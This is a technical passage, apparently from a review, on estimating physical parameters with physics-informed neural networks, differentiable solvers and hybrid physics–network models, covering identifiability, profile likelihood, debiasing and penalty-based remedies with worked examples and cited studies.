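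One of the six failed checks was to freeze the network and learn the Reynolds number (Re) by gradient descent, but Re stayed near its starting value. If that check used the same residual, the two methods minimise the same function, and gradient descent probably failed because its steps were too small. The equations contain 1/Re, so the gradient with respect to Re has a factor of 1/Re², which is 1/10,000 at Re = 100.

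The sweep recovers the value used in training, which may not be the true one. In an inverse problem, it would return the network's estimate, including any bias in it.

A low loss is more informative when it includes the measurements and the inverse problem is stable, meaning that small changes in the data change the answer only slightly. Caforio, Holler and Höfler (2025), in *On Parameter Identification in Three-Dimensional Elasticity and Discretisation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, proved a bound on the error in estimating an elastic body's stiffness when the stiffness varies from place to place. They assume that the stiffness is smooth and that the displacements throughout the body and the forces on its surface are known. When the loss L is small, the largest stiffness error away from the surface is at most a constant times L^(ν/8), where ν here is an exponent between 0 and 1.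 A loss of zero would therefore mean the correct stiffness. However, halving the bound requires reducing the loss at least 256-fold, so the guarantee is weak at the losses that training actually reaches.

### Profile likelihood

Unlike the checks above, profile likelihood shows which other values of the coefficient the data would allow. It fixes one parameter at a series of values, re-optimises all the others each time and records the best log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under the fitted model. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* explains that the re-optimised parameters include the weights of any network in the model. The values of the fixed parameter whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest form a 95 per cent confidence interval.

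*Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) calls a parameter practically identifiable if this interval is bounded on both sides. In the earlier example, f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ, with one measurement of 1.001 and a noise level of 0.01, the profile stays above −1.92 for every θ greater than about 49. The data therefore set a lower limit on θ but no upper one. The Fisher information uses only the curvature at the best fit and gives a bounded interval, 1,000 ± 19,600, which includes negative values that the measurement rules out.

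The other parameters must be re-optimised at each value of the one being varied, or that parameter can look well determined when it is not. In the low-pass filter, varying R with C held fixed gives a sharp minimum, but refitting C for each R compensates exactly and gives a flat profile. The residual sweeps of McShannon and Dietrich and of Zhang and Tao hold the whole field fixed, so they show which coefficient value gives a trained network the lowest residual, but not how many other values would also fit the data.

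A true profile likelihood for a PINN requires retraining the network at every parameter value tested. The resulting interval is also hard to interpret, because the physics penalty usually has no probabilistic meaning and changing its weight λ can change the interval's width. With a conventional solver, the method was well calibrated in Zhang and Tao's simulations, where the 95 per cent intervals contained the true coefficient in 2,284 of 2,400 cases. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) describes the method as a good compromise between the information it provides and the computation it requires.

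*A Physics-Chemistry-Informed Neural Network (PCINN) for Real-Time Spatial-ALD Coverage Prediction* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies profiles to a model of thin-film coating. A small network predicts the gas concentration at the surface, and fixed chemical equations convert it into coverage. The adsorption rate and the concentration appear only as a product, so coverage data can determine only that product. The desorption rate is A·exp(−E/k_BT), where A is a prefactor, E an energy, T the temperature and k_B Boltzmann's constant. At one temperature, multiplying A by ten and raising E by k_BT·ln 10 leaves the rate unchanged.

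Simulated data at four temperatures reduced this trade-off but did not remove it. The 95 per cent interval for A still spanned a factor of about four. When A was fixed at its true value, the fit recovered E to within 0.3 per cent, but in practice the value of A would have to come from another source.

The problem grows when the unknown is a function instead of a number. Mototake and Sasaki (2025), in *Uncertainties in Physics-informed Inverse Problems*, studied a simplified model of magnetised fluids and found that the unknown coefficient functions were not unique until they added geometric constraints. These constraints supplied knowledge about the system that a physics loss does not supply by itself. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* also states that physical constraints do not generally make an unidentifiable problem identifiable.

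### Bayesian and debiased estimates

A Bayesian PINN returns a range for the coefficient instead of one value. It combines a prior probability distribution over the network's weights and the coefficient with the data to produce a posterior distribution. The usual test is coverage, meaning how often a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value.

Repeated training is a poor way to estimate the uncertainty in a recovered constant. In the two-dimensional vortex at σ = 0.5, all 30 of Jekic and colleagues' networks gave viscosities between 0.084 and 0.097, so an interval based on their spread would have excluded the true value of 0.1. A Bayesian interval will also miss the true value if it is centred on a biased estimate and is too narrow to allow for the bias.

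The choice of prior also affects coverage. Shih, Jiang and Liang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Extended Fiducial Inference*, point out that the prior needed for intervals with correct coverage cannot be determined without additional information. The same applies to the dropout rate in a method that needs less computation and randomly switches off parts of the network.

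Tan, Wang and McBeth (2025) proposed an evidential PINN, which builds uncertainty into the loss, and found that its coverage was closer to the nominal level than a Bayesian PINN's. *Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Scientific Discovery* (2025) reports the same advantage over both a Bayesian PINN and an ensemble of networks on two test equations. The insulin sensitivities that the model estimated from clinical glucose tests separated healthy from diabetic patients. This makes the estimates useful for diagnosis but does not establish that the individual values are right.

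Flores, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, derive the uncertainty from mathematical bounds on the PINN's error and use it to estimate cosmological parameters. The method in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) is more cautious, accepting a learned solution only if its certified error is no worse than that of a conventional baseline. According to the survey *Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems* (2026), uncertainty estimates for such methods are still far from mature.

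Atchade and Mukherjee (2026) address the bias most directly, in *PDE-constrained inverse problems at the √n rate via debiased physics-informed neural networks*. In a well-behaved statistical problem, the error of an estimated coefficient shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of measurements, so four times the data halves the error. An ordinary PINN's coefficient typically converges more slowly, at the rate of the fitted field. For example, if a function of two variables has four derivatives, the error in estimating its second derivatives shrinks at best as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times the data.

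Atchade and Mukherjee restore the √n rate in two steps. They first fit the field with a network and obtain a rough estimate of the coefficient. They then correct the equation that defines the coefficient, using an idea from double machine learning, a statistical method for estimating a few parameters alongside a flexible function.

The decay equation shows how the correction works. Let ω(t) be a weight that falls to zero at both ends of the interval, which removes the end effects seen earlier. The coefficient solves ∫ωû(û′ + kû) dt = 0. If û = u + e, the error disturbs the left side, to first order, by ∫ωu(e′ + ke) dt. Integration by parts turns this into

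∫g·e dt, with g = (2kω − ω′)u

The error e is unknown, but each difference yᵢ − û(tᵢ) equals the noise minus e(tᵢ). If the measurement times are spread uniformly over an interval of length 1, the average of g(tᵢ)(yᵢ − û(tᵢ)) therefore estimates −∫g·e dt. Adding this average cancels the disturbance. In practice, g is computed from the fitted curve and the rough coefficient.

Atchade and Mukherjee proved that the corrected estimate converges at the √n rate and is approximately normally distributed for large n, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid. Their Bayesian version replaces the likelihood with a corrected one. Its posterior narrows at the same rate, and its credible intervals match the confidence intervals in large samples. The proofs assume that the equation is right, that its coefficients are identifiable and that the measurement points come from a known distribution.

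The correction removes only effects proportional to e. The 9 per cent underestimate in the decay example comes from the e² term. The theory assumes that the fitted field improves fast enough with more data for this term to become negligible. With few or very noisy measurements, that part of the bias can remain.

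## Numerical solvers of physical equations as network layers

Unlike a PINN, a differentiable solver computes its predictions directly from the physical parameter, as the trapezoidal filter layer does. Mitusch, Funke and Kuchta (2021), in *Hybrid FEM-NN models*, call this a strong constraint. Every prediction made during training solves the discretised equation, so training does not have to balance fitting the data against satisfying the physics. The predictions still depend on the parameter after training, but its learned value is less certain to be correct.

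### From one time step to a recurrent network

Take exponential decay again, du/dt = −ku. Euler's method, the simplest numerical solver, treats the rate of change as constant over a step of length h:

uₙ₊₁ = uₙ − hkuₙ = (1 − kh)uₙ

This is a layer with one unit, whose weight is 1 − kh. Repeating it N times gives N layers that share one trainable number, k. Networks that apply the same operation at every step and pass a state from each step to the next are called recurrent. Engineers used them for speech and text long before they used them for physics.

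The wave equation works the same way with a larger state. Let u be the height of a wave on a grid of cells, c the wave speed in each cell and f the source. The standard finite-difference step is

uₜ₊₁ = 2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ + c²Δt²∇²uₜ + Δt²fₜ

The state consists of the two latest wave fields. On a line of cells, the curvature ∇²u at a cell is the sum of its two neighbours minus twice its own value, divided by the square of the cell width. This is a convolution with the fixed numbers 1, −2 and 1, an operation that image-processing networks run very fast. Training changes only c.

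### How gradients reach the parameter

Suppose the loss for the decay network is L = (u_N − y)², where y is a measurement at the last step. Backpropagation starts from λ_N = 2(u_N − y) and runs the steps in reverse:

λₙ = (1 − kh)λₙ₊₁

∂L/∂k = −h · (λ₁u₀ + λ₂u₁ + … + λ_N u_N₋₁)

Each λₙ is the sensitivity of the loss to the state at step n. Scientists who fit physical models call λ the adjoint, and they were writing their own code to compute it well before deep learning software existed. In *Seismic Full-Waveform Inversion Using Deep Learning Tools and Techniques*, Richardson (2018) showed that backpropagation and the adjoint calculation have the same equations for the wave equation.

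The sum contains every past state, so the software has to store them all. A three-dimensional grid with 500 cells a side takes half a gigabyte per wave field in single precision, and 4,000 time steps would need about two terabytes. Seismic codes avoid this by compressing the fields, saving only some of them or recomputing them during the backward pass. Richardson expected realistic surveys to need a hand-written adjoint for this reason.

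Implicit solvers need a different treatment. They define the new state S as the solution of an equation F(S, θ) = 0, where θ stands for the parameters, and usually find it by Newton's method, which takes several iterations. Backpropagating through the iterations is wasteful, because only the solution matters. Differentiating F = 0 at the solution gives

(∂F/∂S)(dS/dθ) + ∂F/∂θ = 0

Solving the linear system (∂F/∂S)ᵀλ = −(∂L/∂S)ᵀ for λ then gives the gradient λᵀ(∂F/∂θ). Mitusch and colleagues point out that this system is linear even when F is not, and that the amount of computation is not multiplied by the number of trainable weights.

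A third method computes the sensitivity s = ∂u/∂k forwards, with the recursion sₙ₊₁ = (1 − kh)sₙ − huₙ, which the solver can run alongside the state without storing earlier states. *Reclaiming First Principles* (2026) builds river-flow models this way, partly because hydrologists are rarely comfortable with deep learning software. Each parameter adds another recursion, so the method suits a model with fifteen parameters much better than one with a million weights.

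### Wave speeds as trainable weights

In full-waveform inversion, seismologists set off a small shock at the surface, record the echoes and look for the underground wave speeds that would reproduce them. The review *Synergizing Deep Learning and Full-Waveform Inversion* (2025) describes an early recurrent network that represented the source, the ground and the recorded response. Richardson wrote the whole procedure as a recurrent network in which each unit is one time step and the weights are the wave speeds.

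The test used a synthetic cross-section 9 kilometres wide and 5.75 deep, divided into 100-metre cells, giving roughly 5,200 speeds to learn. Richardson trained on 80 simulated shots and held back ten. With the Adam optimiser, the speeds in the sediments mostly matched the true ones after 400 shot evaluations, and parts of a fast salt body were about right. Plain stochastic gradient descent recovered only shallow features. L-BFGS-B, which used all the shots for every update, had barely changed the starting model after 1,200 evaluations. The layers and data were the same in each case, so the learned speeds partly reflect how far the optimiser had converged. Richardson judged the match from images and gave no average error. The simulated shots also seem to come from the same solver used for fitting, in which case any numerical errors would have cancelled.

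The gradient for the speed in a cell is proportional to the curvature of the wave there, so a cell that no wave reaches keeps its starting value. *Numerical analysis of a deep learning formulation of elastic full waveform inversion* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extended the network to elastic waves, where each cell has three parameters, a density ρ and two stiffnesses, λ and μ. The two wave speeds are √((λ + 2μ)/ρ) and √(μ/ρ). Multiplying all three parameters by the same factor leaves both speeds unchanged, so arrival times carry no information about density, which has to be inferred from the strength of the echoes. Errors in one parameter then cause errors in the others, which seismologists call cross-talk. Zhang and colleagues found that a penalty on rough models reduced it. They also note that training the two speeds and the density, instead of λ, μ and ρ, can lead to a markedly different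 final model, although the two sets contain the same information.

The same layer can have weights with no true value. Hughes, Williamson and colleagues (2019), in *Wave Physics as an Analog Recurrent Neural Network*, played recordings of three spoken vowels into one side of a simulated material and trained the wave speeds inside it until most of the energy reached the detector assigned to the right vowel. The trained material classified 86 per cent of unseen recordings correctly. The learned speeds describe a design that someone could try to build, rather than an existing material.

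### Masses and lengths in a slider-crank mechanism

*Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics* (De Groote, Kikken and colleagues, 2019) models a real machine in which a motor turns a 5-centimetre crank, and a connecting rod moves a slider back and forth against a spring. The state is the crank's angle and angular speed. The physics layer computes the angular acceleration from the motor's torque and seven parameters (three masses, two lengths, an inertia and a friction coefficient), then takes an Euler step of half a millisecond. A small neural network inside the layer supplies the unknown force on the slider.

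Each run trained three of the seven parameters on 20 recordings of 0.4 seconds each. Training started from random guesses up to 50 per cent off, and the fixed parameters varied by up to 10 per cent between runs. The slider's mass, the inertia and the friction coefficient converged together, to 0.77 kilograms, 0.0034 kg m² and 0.007 N m s. A second set, with the crank length in place of the slider's mass, also converged. Only the crank length had a direct measurement to compare with. The other three values are supported only by agreement between runs, which is weaker evidence.

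When De Groote and colleagues trained the crank length and the slider's mass together, neither converged well. Their sensitivity analysis had predicted this, because the two parameters change the output in nearly the same way. With a long rod, the slider's speed is roughly the crank length l times the angular speed times the sine of the angle, so its kinetic energy depends on l and the slider's mass m mainly through the product ml². A crank 10 per cent longer with a slider 17 per cent lighter would behave almost identically, and the small network could compensate for most of the remaining difference by rescaling its force.

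They also compared two ways of training the same layer. The first predicted a single step from each measured state. The second ran the layer for 300 steps, or 0.15 seconds, before comparing the result with the data, and its prediction error on unseen recordings was a third lower. The state changes very little in a half-millisecond step, so a slightly wrong model adds little to the training error over one step, but its errors add up over 300.

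### Inspecting the trained filters of an optical fibre

Light pulses in a long fibre suffer from dispersion, which spreads them out, and from a nonlinear effect that rotates the phase of the light in proportion to its power. With u for the light's amplitude, z for distance and t for time, the governing equation is

u_z = −(α/2)u − i(β/2)u_tt + iγ|u|²u

where α is the loss, β the dispersion and γ the strength of the nonlinear effect. The usual solver splits the fibre into short sections of length δ and applies the effects in turn. Dispersion becomes a filter with frequency response exp(iβω²δ/2), and the nonlinear effect multiplies each sample by exp(iγδ|u|²). This alternation of linear filters and simple nonlinear functions is also the structure of a deep neural network. A receiver can undo the distortion by running the steps backwards, which engineers call digital backpropagation. The name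 has nothing to do with the training method.

In *Physics-Based Deep Learning for Fiber-Optic Communication Systems*, Häger and Pfister (2020) replaced the dispersion filter in each step with a short trainable one. They simulated a 2,000-kilometre link with 25 steps and shortened the filters during training until their lengths alternated between five and three coefficients. The network reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 23.5 decibels, about 2 decibels below that of standard digital backpropagation. An earlier design that reused one filter in every step needed 70 coefficients per step for the same result.

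Häger and Pfister then examined the trained filters. A perfect dispersion filter changes only the phase, so its gain is 1 at every frequency. The gains of the trained filters were far from flat, and each was a much worse dispersion filter than a conventionally designed one. However, the product of the 25 responses was almost perfectly flat across the signal's band. When one filter is reused, its errors compound, so a gain of 1.02 at some frequency becomes 1.64 after 25 steps. Training had found filters whose errors cancel. Reading the learned parameters therefore gave an insight into filter design, but it is the product of the filters that corresponds to the fibre, and no single filter describes its own stretch.

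Two further results support this reading. The best filters depended on the power of the transmitted signal, whereas the fibre's dispersion does not. Häger and Pfister also kept the nonlinear coefficients fixed because they proved that training them as well would be redundant. For example, doubling one filter doubles the signal that enters the next nonlinear step, but dividing that step's coefficient by four and halving the following filter restores the original output exactly.

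Sasai, Nakamura and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-oriented learning of nonlinear Schrödinger equation*, used the same structure to measure the fibre. They trained only two numbers for each 2-kilometre step, its dispersion and a nonlinear coefficient that falls as the signal loses power. If all the steps were linear, their filters would multiply into one and only the total dispersion could be determined. The nonlinear steps between them make the order matter, so in principle each location affects the received signal differently.

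On a real 280-kilometre link, the learned power profile followed that of a reflectometer, the standard instrument for measuring it, and showed extra losses of 2 and 5 decibels where Sasai and colleagues had inserted them. Some of the dips were too shallow where the light had become too weak for the nonlinear effect to show. The dispersion profile was less accurate. A 70-kilometre span of low-dispersion fibre appeared as a sharp peak instead of a plateau. Training had started with every step set to the average dispersion, which already gave the right total. Any change in that total raised the training loss so steeply that the values could hardly move.

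The power profile also became less reliable over longer distances. On a 2,080-kilometre link, the coefficients near the transmitter were too low, even after Sasai and colleagues had rescaled the profile to fit the reflectometer. Their explanation is that running the steps backwards also amplifies noise, and smaller coefficients limit this effect. The profile stayed within 2.5 decibels of the reflectometer, a factor of about 1.8 in power, for up to about 1,000 kilometres at a launch power of 1 milliwatt and 1,400 at 2.5 milliwatts.

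### Numerical error absorbed by the parameter

A parameter can be wrong even with perfect data, the right equation and nothing else to learn. Let the true decay rate be 1 per second and let measurements arrive every half second. The true signal shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.5) = 0.607 between measurements, and an Euler layer with h = 0.5 shrinks it by 1 − 0.5k. Training can make the two equal:

k = (1 − e^(−0.5)) / 0.5 = 0.787

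The loss is then exactly zero, and the learned rate is 21 per cent too low. A different solver or step gives a different rate, again with a perfect fit:

| Step (seconds) | Euler | Implicit Euler | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.787 | 1.297 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 1.052 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 1.000 |

Implicit Euler uses the rate of change at the end of the step and errs in the opposite direction from explicit Euler. The trapezoidal rule averages the rates at the start and end, so its error shrinks with the square of the step size.

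The rate of 0.787 works only with the solver that produced it. An Euler solver that uses this rate with steps of 0.1 seconds predicts that 44 per cent of the signal remains after one second, but the true figure is 37 per cent. Held-out data with the same half-second spacing would not reveal the problem.

Hydrologists know this error from practice. In *When ancient numerical demons meet physics-informed machine learning*, Song, Knoben and colleagues (2024) trained the river-flow model HBV on 671 American river basins, with a neural network choosing its parameters. One version used daily explicit steps and computed the water flows one after another. The other used implicit Euler steps to solve for all the flows at once, and an adjoint to compute gradients. The median score was 0.73 for the explicit version and 0.72 for the implicit one, on a common scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The implicit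 version was clearly better at low flows, so the parameters had not absorbed all of the numerical error.

Some learned parameters differed between the versions. In North Dakota, Florida and along the Gulf coast, the explicit version learned a higher value for an exponent that reduces runoff from dry soil. Song and colleagues attribute this to the explicit version calculating runoff before evaporation, when too much water was still available, so that it needed a larger exponent to compensate. The maps of parameter values still looked broadly alike. Earlier studies of single basins had found much larger shifts. The shifts were probably smaller here because the same network had to work for all 671 basins.

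The comparison does not show which values are right. The implicit version also let one more parameter vary from day to day, which could explain some of the differences. Implicit Euler has an error too, as the table shows, so with daily steps its parameters would also depend on the step size. Shortening the explicit steps made the fit vary with the parameters more as it did in the implicit version, but it did not improve the predictions, perhaps because the rainfall data were daily.

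### Conditions for recovering the true value

A parameter learned through a solver should equal the physical quantity if the layer includes every process that matters, its time steps are small enough and the data determine the parameter. If more than one of these conditions fails, the resulting errors can partly cancel. Suppose a quantity decays at a true rate of k = 1 per second and also leaks away at 0.2 per second, but the layer models only the decay. Training through an accurate solver would give k = 1.2, while training through an Euler layer with half-second steps would give k = 0.90. The Euler estimate is closer to the true value only because the missing leak raises it and the coarse steps lower it.

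Resolution is the easiest condition to check, by halving the step and training again. In the original decay example, this raises the rate learned with Euler's method from 0.787 to 0.885, so the solver is affecting the answer. Euler's error is roughly proportional to the step, so adding the same increase again gives 0.983, within 2 per cent of the true rate. Sensitivity analysis like De Groote and colleagues' can reveal parameters that the data cannot separate. Missing physics is harder to detect because the remaining parameters may adjust until the fit looks good. The surest test for it is a separate measurement, such as the reflectometer's.

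## Physical models with a free network added

When a physical model leaves out a process, its parameters shift to compensate, as the decay rate did when the solver layer omitted a leak. Researchers add a free neural network to represent the missing process, so that the parameters can stay near their true values. However, the network may also fit part of what the physical model describes, and then the data no longer determine the parameters.

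### Additive, composed and differential forms

The simplest hybrid model adds the outputs of the two parts:

y = f(x; θ) + g(x; φ)

In a composed model, a neural network transforms the physical model's output, as in y = g(x, f(x; θ); φ), where f is the physical model with parameters θ and g is the network with weights φ. For example, f might compute a pendulum's angle, and g might turn that angle into the image that a camera would record.

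The network can also go inside a differential equation:

du/dt = f(u; θ) + g(u; φ)

A numerical solver then turns the sum of the physical model and the network into predictions. *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning* (2020) introduced the name "universal differential equation" for any differential equation that a universal approximator defines in full or in part. A universal approximator is a function, such as a large neural network, that can match any continuous function as closely as desired. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* lists "hybrid neural ODE" and "mechanistic neural ODE" (ordinary differential equation) as other names. If the network supplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, the model is a plain neural ODE.

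*Scalable Artificial Intelligence for Science* (2024) describes a model of reacting chemicals in which one network learns how the substances spread and another learns how they react. It also describes making the learned part readable by searching, after training, for a short formula that reproduces the network. This works better than searching for the whole equation at once.

### Why the data do not choose the parameter

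Suppose an additive model fits the data with parameter θ and network g. For any other value θ′, the network

g′(x) = g(x) + f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′)

gives exactly the same predictions. If the network can represent any function, the best achievable loss is therefore the same for every θ. The profile likelihood of θ would be flat. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a better optimiser.

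Takeishi and Kalousis (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models*. Their version also covers composed models, provided that the combined model can approximate any function for every value of θ. Real networks are finite, but the conclusion holds approximately whenever the network is much more flexible than the physical model.

Kon, Bruijnen and colleagues (2022) give an example from motor control in *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control*, simplified here. The controller must compute a motor command from a desired position r, and the correct command is 2r. The physical part is θr, and the network has a single unit, w·max(r, 0), which passes positive inputs and blocks negative ones. If all the training positions are positive, θ = 2 with w = 0 fits perfectly, but so does θ = 5 with w = −3. The second controller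 fails when r is negative, because the network then outputs zero and the command is 5r instead of 2r. *Physics-guided neural networks for feedforward control* (2022) notes that the parameters of such a model can drift even during a single training run without improving the fit.

In differential equations, the data may determine the sum of the physical term and the neural network but not how to divide it between them. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) proves that the right-hand side of a neural ODE is identifiable if and only if the data determine the full state. In du/dt = −ku + g(u), where g is a neural network, measurements of u can therefore determine −ku + g(u), but k could take any value. The paper finds that several such hybrid models provide no more mechanistic knowledge than a plain neural ODE.

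The argument fails if the network cannot imitate the physical term. In du/dt = −ku + g(v), where v is a second measured quantity that varies independently of u, no choice of g can replace −ku, so k is identifiable. In most hybrid models, the physical term and the network share their inputs, so choosing θ requires a criterion other than the fit. Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues argue in *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations* (2024) that such models need rigorous uncertainty estimates for both the physical parameters and the network.

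### Penalising the size of the network

The most common remedy is to use the smallest network output that still lets the model fit the data. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called APHYNITY, which minimises the size of the output, ‖g‖, subject to the condition that the model reproduces the observed trajectories. Each training step solves the equation from the measured starting states, computes the trajectory error E and adjusts all the parameters by gradient descent to reduce ‖g‖ + λE. The method then increases λ by an amount proportional to E, so the error gets more weight until the model fits exactly.

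Yin and colleagues proved that the solution is unique if the set of possible physical models is closed and convex, as it is when the parameters are coefficients of known terms. The physical part is then the model in that set closest to the true dynamics, which is their projection onto the set.

They tested the method on simulated data, sometimes leaving terms out of the physical model. The average errors in the physical parameters were:

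| System and physical model | Physics alone | With network, no penalty | APHYNITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion, reactions missing | 67.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Reaction–diffusion, complete | 0.17% | 25.4% | 0.096% |
| Damped wave, damping missing | 10.4% | 0.51% | 0.31% |
| Damped wave, complete | 1.38% | 0.71% | 0.70% |
| Pendulum, friction missing | 13.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Pendulum, complete | 0.45% | 4.65% | 0.39% |

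Yin and colleagues also give the 8.4 per cent figure as 6.39 per cent. When the physics was incomplete, most of the improvement came from adding a network rather than from the penalty. The penalty mattered most when the physics was complete. Adding an unpenalised network to the full reaction–diffusion equation raised the error from 0.17 to 25.4 per cent, but with APHYNITY's penalty the error stayed below 0.1 per cent. The trained network's squared norm also indicated whether the physics was incomplete, as it was 67 without the reaction terms and about a millionth with them.

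### A unique answer that is not the true one

The uniqueness theorem does not guarantee that the projection is the true physical model. Suppose the data follow y = 2x + x³, with x spread uniformly between −1 and 1, and the hybrid model is y = ax + g(x). The true linear coefficient is 2. An exact fit requires g(x) = (2 − a)x + x³, and its mean square is smallest at

a = 2 + (mean of x⁴)/(mean of x²) = 2 + (1/5)/(1/3) = 2.6

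The network then learns x³ − 0.6x, whose mean square is 0.023, compared with 0.143 for x³. Both versions fit perfectly, but the penalty is about six times larger for the correct slope. A straight line can match part of the cubic term over this range, and minimizing the penalty moves that part into the physical model.

The slope also depends on how the designer measures the size of g. Minimising the mean absolute value of g gives a slope of 2.5, and minimising its largest value gives 2.75. Takeishi and Kalousis also mention penalising the correlation between the two parts' outputs. In this example, that penalty is zero at a = 2.6 but also at a = 0, where the physical part contributes nothing.

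The value 2.6 gives the best linear description of the data in the least-squares sense, and ordinary linear regression gives the same slope without a network. Suppose y is the force needed to stretch a spring by x. An engineer who wants a single stiffness for a simple controller that works over the whole range should use about 2.6. But small vibrations depend on the stiffness near x = 0, which is 2. Their frequency is proportional to the square root of the stiffness, so using 2.6 would make the predicted frequency 14 per cent too high.

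The best linear description also depends on the range of the data. If x runs from −L to L, the slope is 2 + 0.6L², which gives 2.15 for L = 0.5 and 4.4 for L = 2. Two laboratories that stretched the same spring by different amounts would report different stiffnesses, and neither could predict the other's result from the linear term alone. The defence therefore works for a parameter that summarises behaviour over a stated range, but not for a physical constant.

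This bias was probably small in Yin and colleagues' pendulum test, because the missing friction depends on velocity, which is almost uncorrelated with the angle in a lightly damped swing. Heavy damping makes the two correlated. In an appendix, they consider the linear pendulum θ″ + aθ + 2θ′ = 0, where θ is now the angle and the true a is 2, and conclude that the smallest network gives a = 2. However, the angle and velocity are strongly correlated along the path they use, θ = e^(−t) cos t. If size means the mean square along that path, as in their experiments, the smallest network gives a = −0.67, which is physically impossible.

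Yin and colleagues also note that, with continuous and exact data, APHYNITY is equivalent to fitting the physical model alone to the observed rates of change. This helps explain the table, because the effect of a missing process builds up over time in a physics-only fit to trajectories but not in a fit to rates of change. The network makes it possible to compare rates without differentiating sparse measurements.

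Takeishi and Kalousis recommend examining a penalty before trusting the value it selects. They give θ to the network as an extra input and train over its whole plausible range, so the model can fit the data at any θ. They can then plot the penalty against θ without retraining. If the curve is flat along a parameter, they suggest not interpreting that parameter. A clear minimum is harder to interpret, since the penalty curve for the spring has one at 2.6.

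### Penalising the gap to a physics-only model

Penalising the size of the network's output does not make sense in a composed model, because a network that draws a pendulum, for example, has to produce a whole image even if the physics is perfect. *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2021) instead penalises the difference between the full model and a reduced version in which a simple function, such as a linear map, replaces the network. For additive models with Gaussian noise, part of this penalty becomes the squared size of the network's output, so the penalty has the same bias as in the spring example.

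The model handles many recordings with different physical parameters. An encoder network estimates the parameters from each recording, and a hybrid decoder model reconstructs the recording from them. A second set of penalties trains the encoder on artificial recordings that the physics-only model generates from known parameters.

In the main test, the physical part described an ideal pendulum, while the simulated pendulums also had friction and an external force. The mean errors were:

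| Model | Error in frequency ω | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 0.232 | 1.55 |
| Hybrid without penalties | 1.04 | 0.370 |
| Hybrid with penalties | 0.229 | 0.363 |

The reconstruction was good, but the average error of 1.04 in ω was very large, given that ω was about 2.15 in one of the test recordings. With the penalties, the frequency was about as accurate as with physics alone, so in this test the network improved the reconstruction but not the parameter estimate. Removing only the penalty on the gap raised the frequency error to 0.889. A test on heat that spreads and drifts gave similar results, with errors in the diffusion coefficient of 0.0103 for physics alone, 0.258 for the unpenalised hybrid and 0.0095 with all the penalties.

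Takeishi and Kalousis also checked the effect of ω by changing it in a trained model, keeping the network's own inputs fixed, and comparing the resulting motion with the true system's. The penalised model matched the true motion better.

### Orthogonality to the physical model

Kon and colleagues penalise only the part of the network's output that the physical model could have produced itself. If the physical model is linear in its parameters θ, its outputs on the training data are Mθ, where each column of the matrix M contains the values of one physical term. A standard decomposition of M gives a matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of M. The penalty is ‖Uᵀg‖², where g is the network's output on the training data, so the part of g perpendicular to that space is not penalised.

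When the penalty reaches zero, Mᵀg = 0. If the model also fits the data exactly, y = Mθ + g, so

Mᵀy = MᵀMθ

This is the equation for an ordinary least-squares fit of the physical model alone. The method therefore gives the spring a slope of 2.6, and in such cases adding the network does not change the parameters. *Unifying Model-Based and Neural Network Feedforward* (2022) describes the aim as putting everything the physical model can capture into its parameters. For the spring, that includes 0.6x from the cubic term, which has a different physical cause.

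Kon, de Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System*, applied the method to a hospital X-ray machine. The physical model had five parameters, including mass and damping. A network with two layers of 30 units supplied the forces from a cable and from complicated friction. The root-mean-square results, in volts at the motor, were:

| Model | Unexplained motor voltage | Network's contribution |
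|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 0.321 | none |
| Hybrid without penalty | 0.046 | 1.410 |
| Hybrid with orthogonality penalty | 0.038 | 0.325 |

Without the penalty, the two parts produced large signals that partly cancelled. With it, the network's contribution was almost the same size as the error left by the physical model alone, as one would expect if the physical parameters had returned to near their physics-only values. In operation, the penalised hybrid reduced the machine's tracking error from 0.117 to 0.029 degrees. Kon and colleagues had no independent measurements of the mass or damping, so their results show that the penalty separated the two parts' contributions more cleanly, but not that the parameters are correct.

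### Double machine learning and temperature sensitivity

Soil and plants release more carbon dioxide when they are warm. Ecologists describe this with a parameter called Q₁₀, the factor by which respiration increases when the temperature rises by 10 degrees:

R = B · Q₁₀^s, with s = (T − T_ref)/10

The Q₁₀ model describes respiration as R = B · Q₁₀^s, with s = (T − T_ref)/10, where T is temperature, T_ref is a fixed reference temperature and B is the base respiration, which depends on season and moisture. In a hybrid model, a neural network supplies B. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024) show in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning* that Q₁₀ becomes unidentifiable if the network also receives the temperature. Dividing Q₁₀ by any positive number c and multiplying B by c^s leaves R unchanged, and a network that receives T can learn the factor c^s.

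They estimate Q₁₀ with double machine learning, which also underlies the debiased estimator for PINNs. Taking logarithms gives log R = b(X) + θs, where b is log B, X stands for the other inputs, such as season, and θ is log Q₁₀. The estimation has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict log R from X.
2. Train another model to predict s from X.
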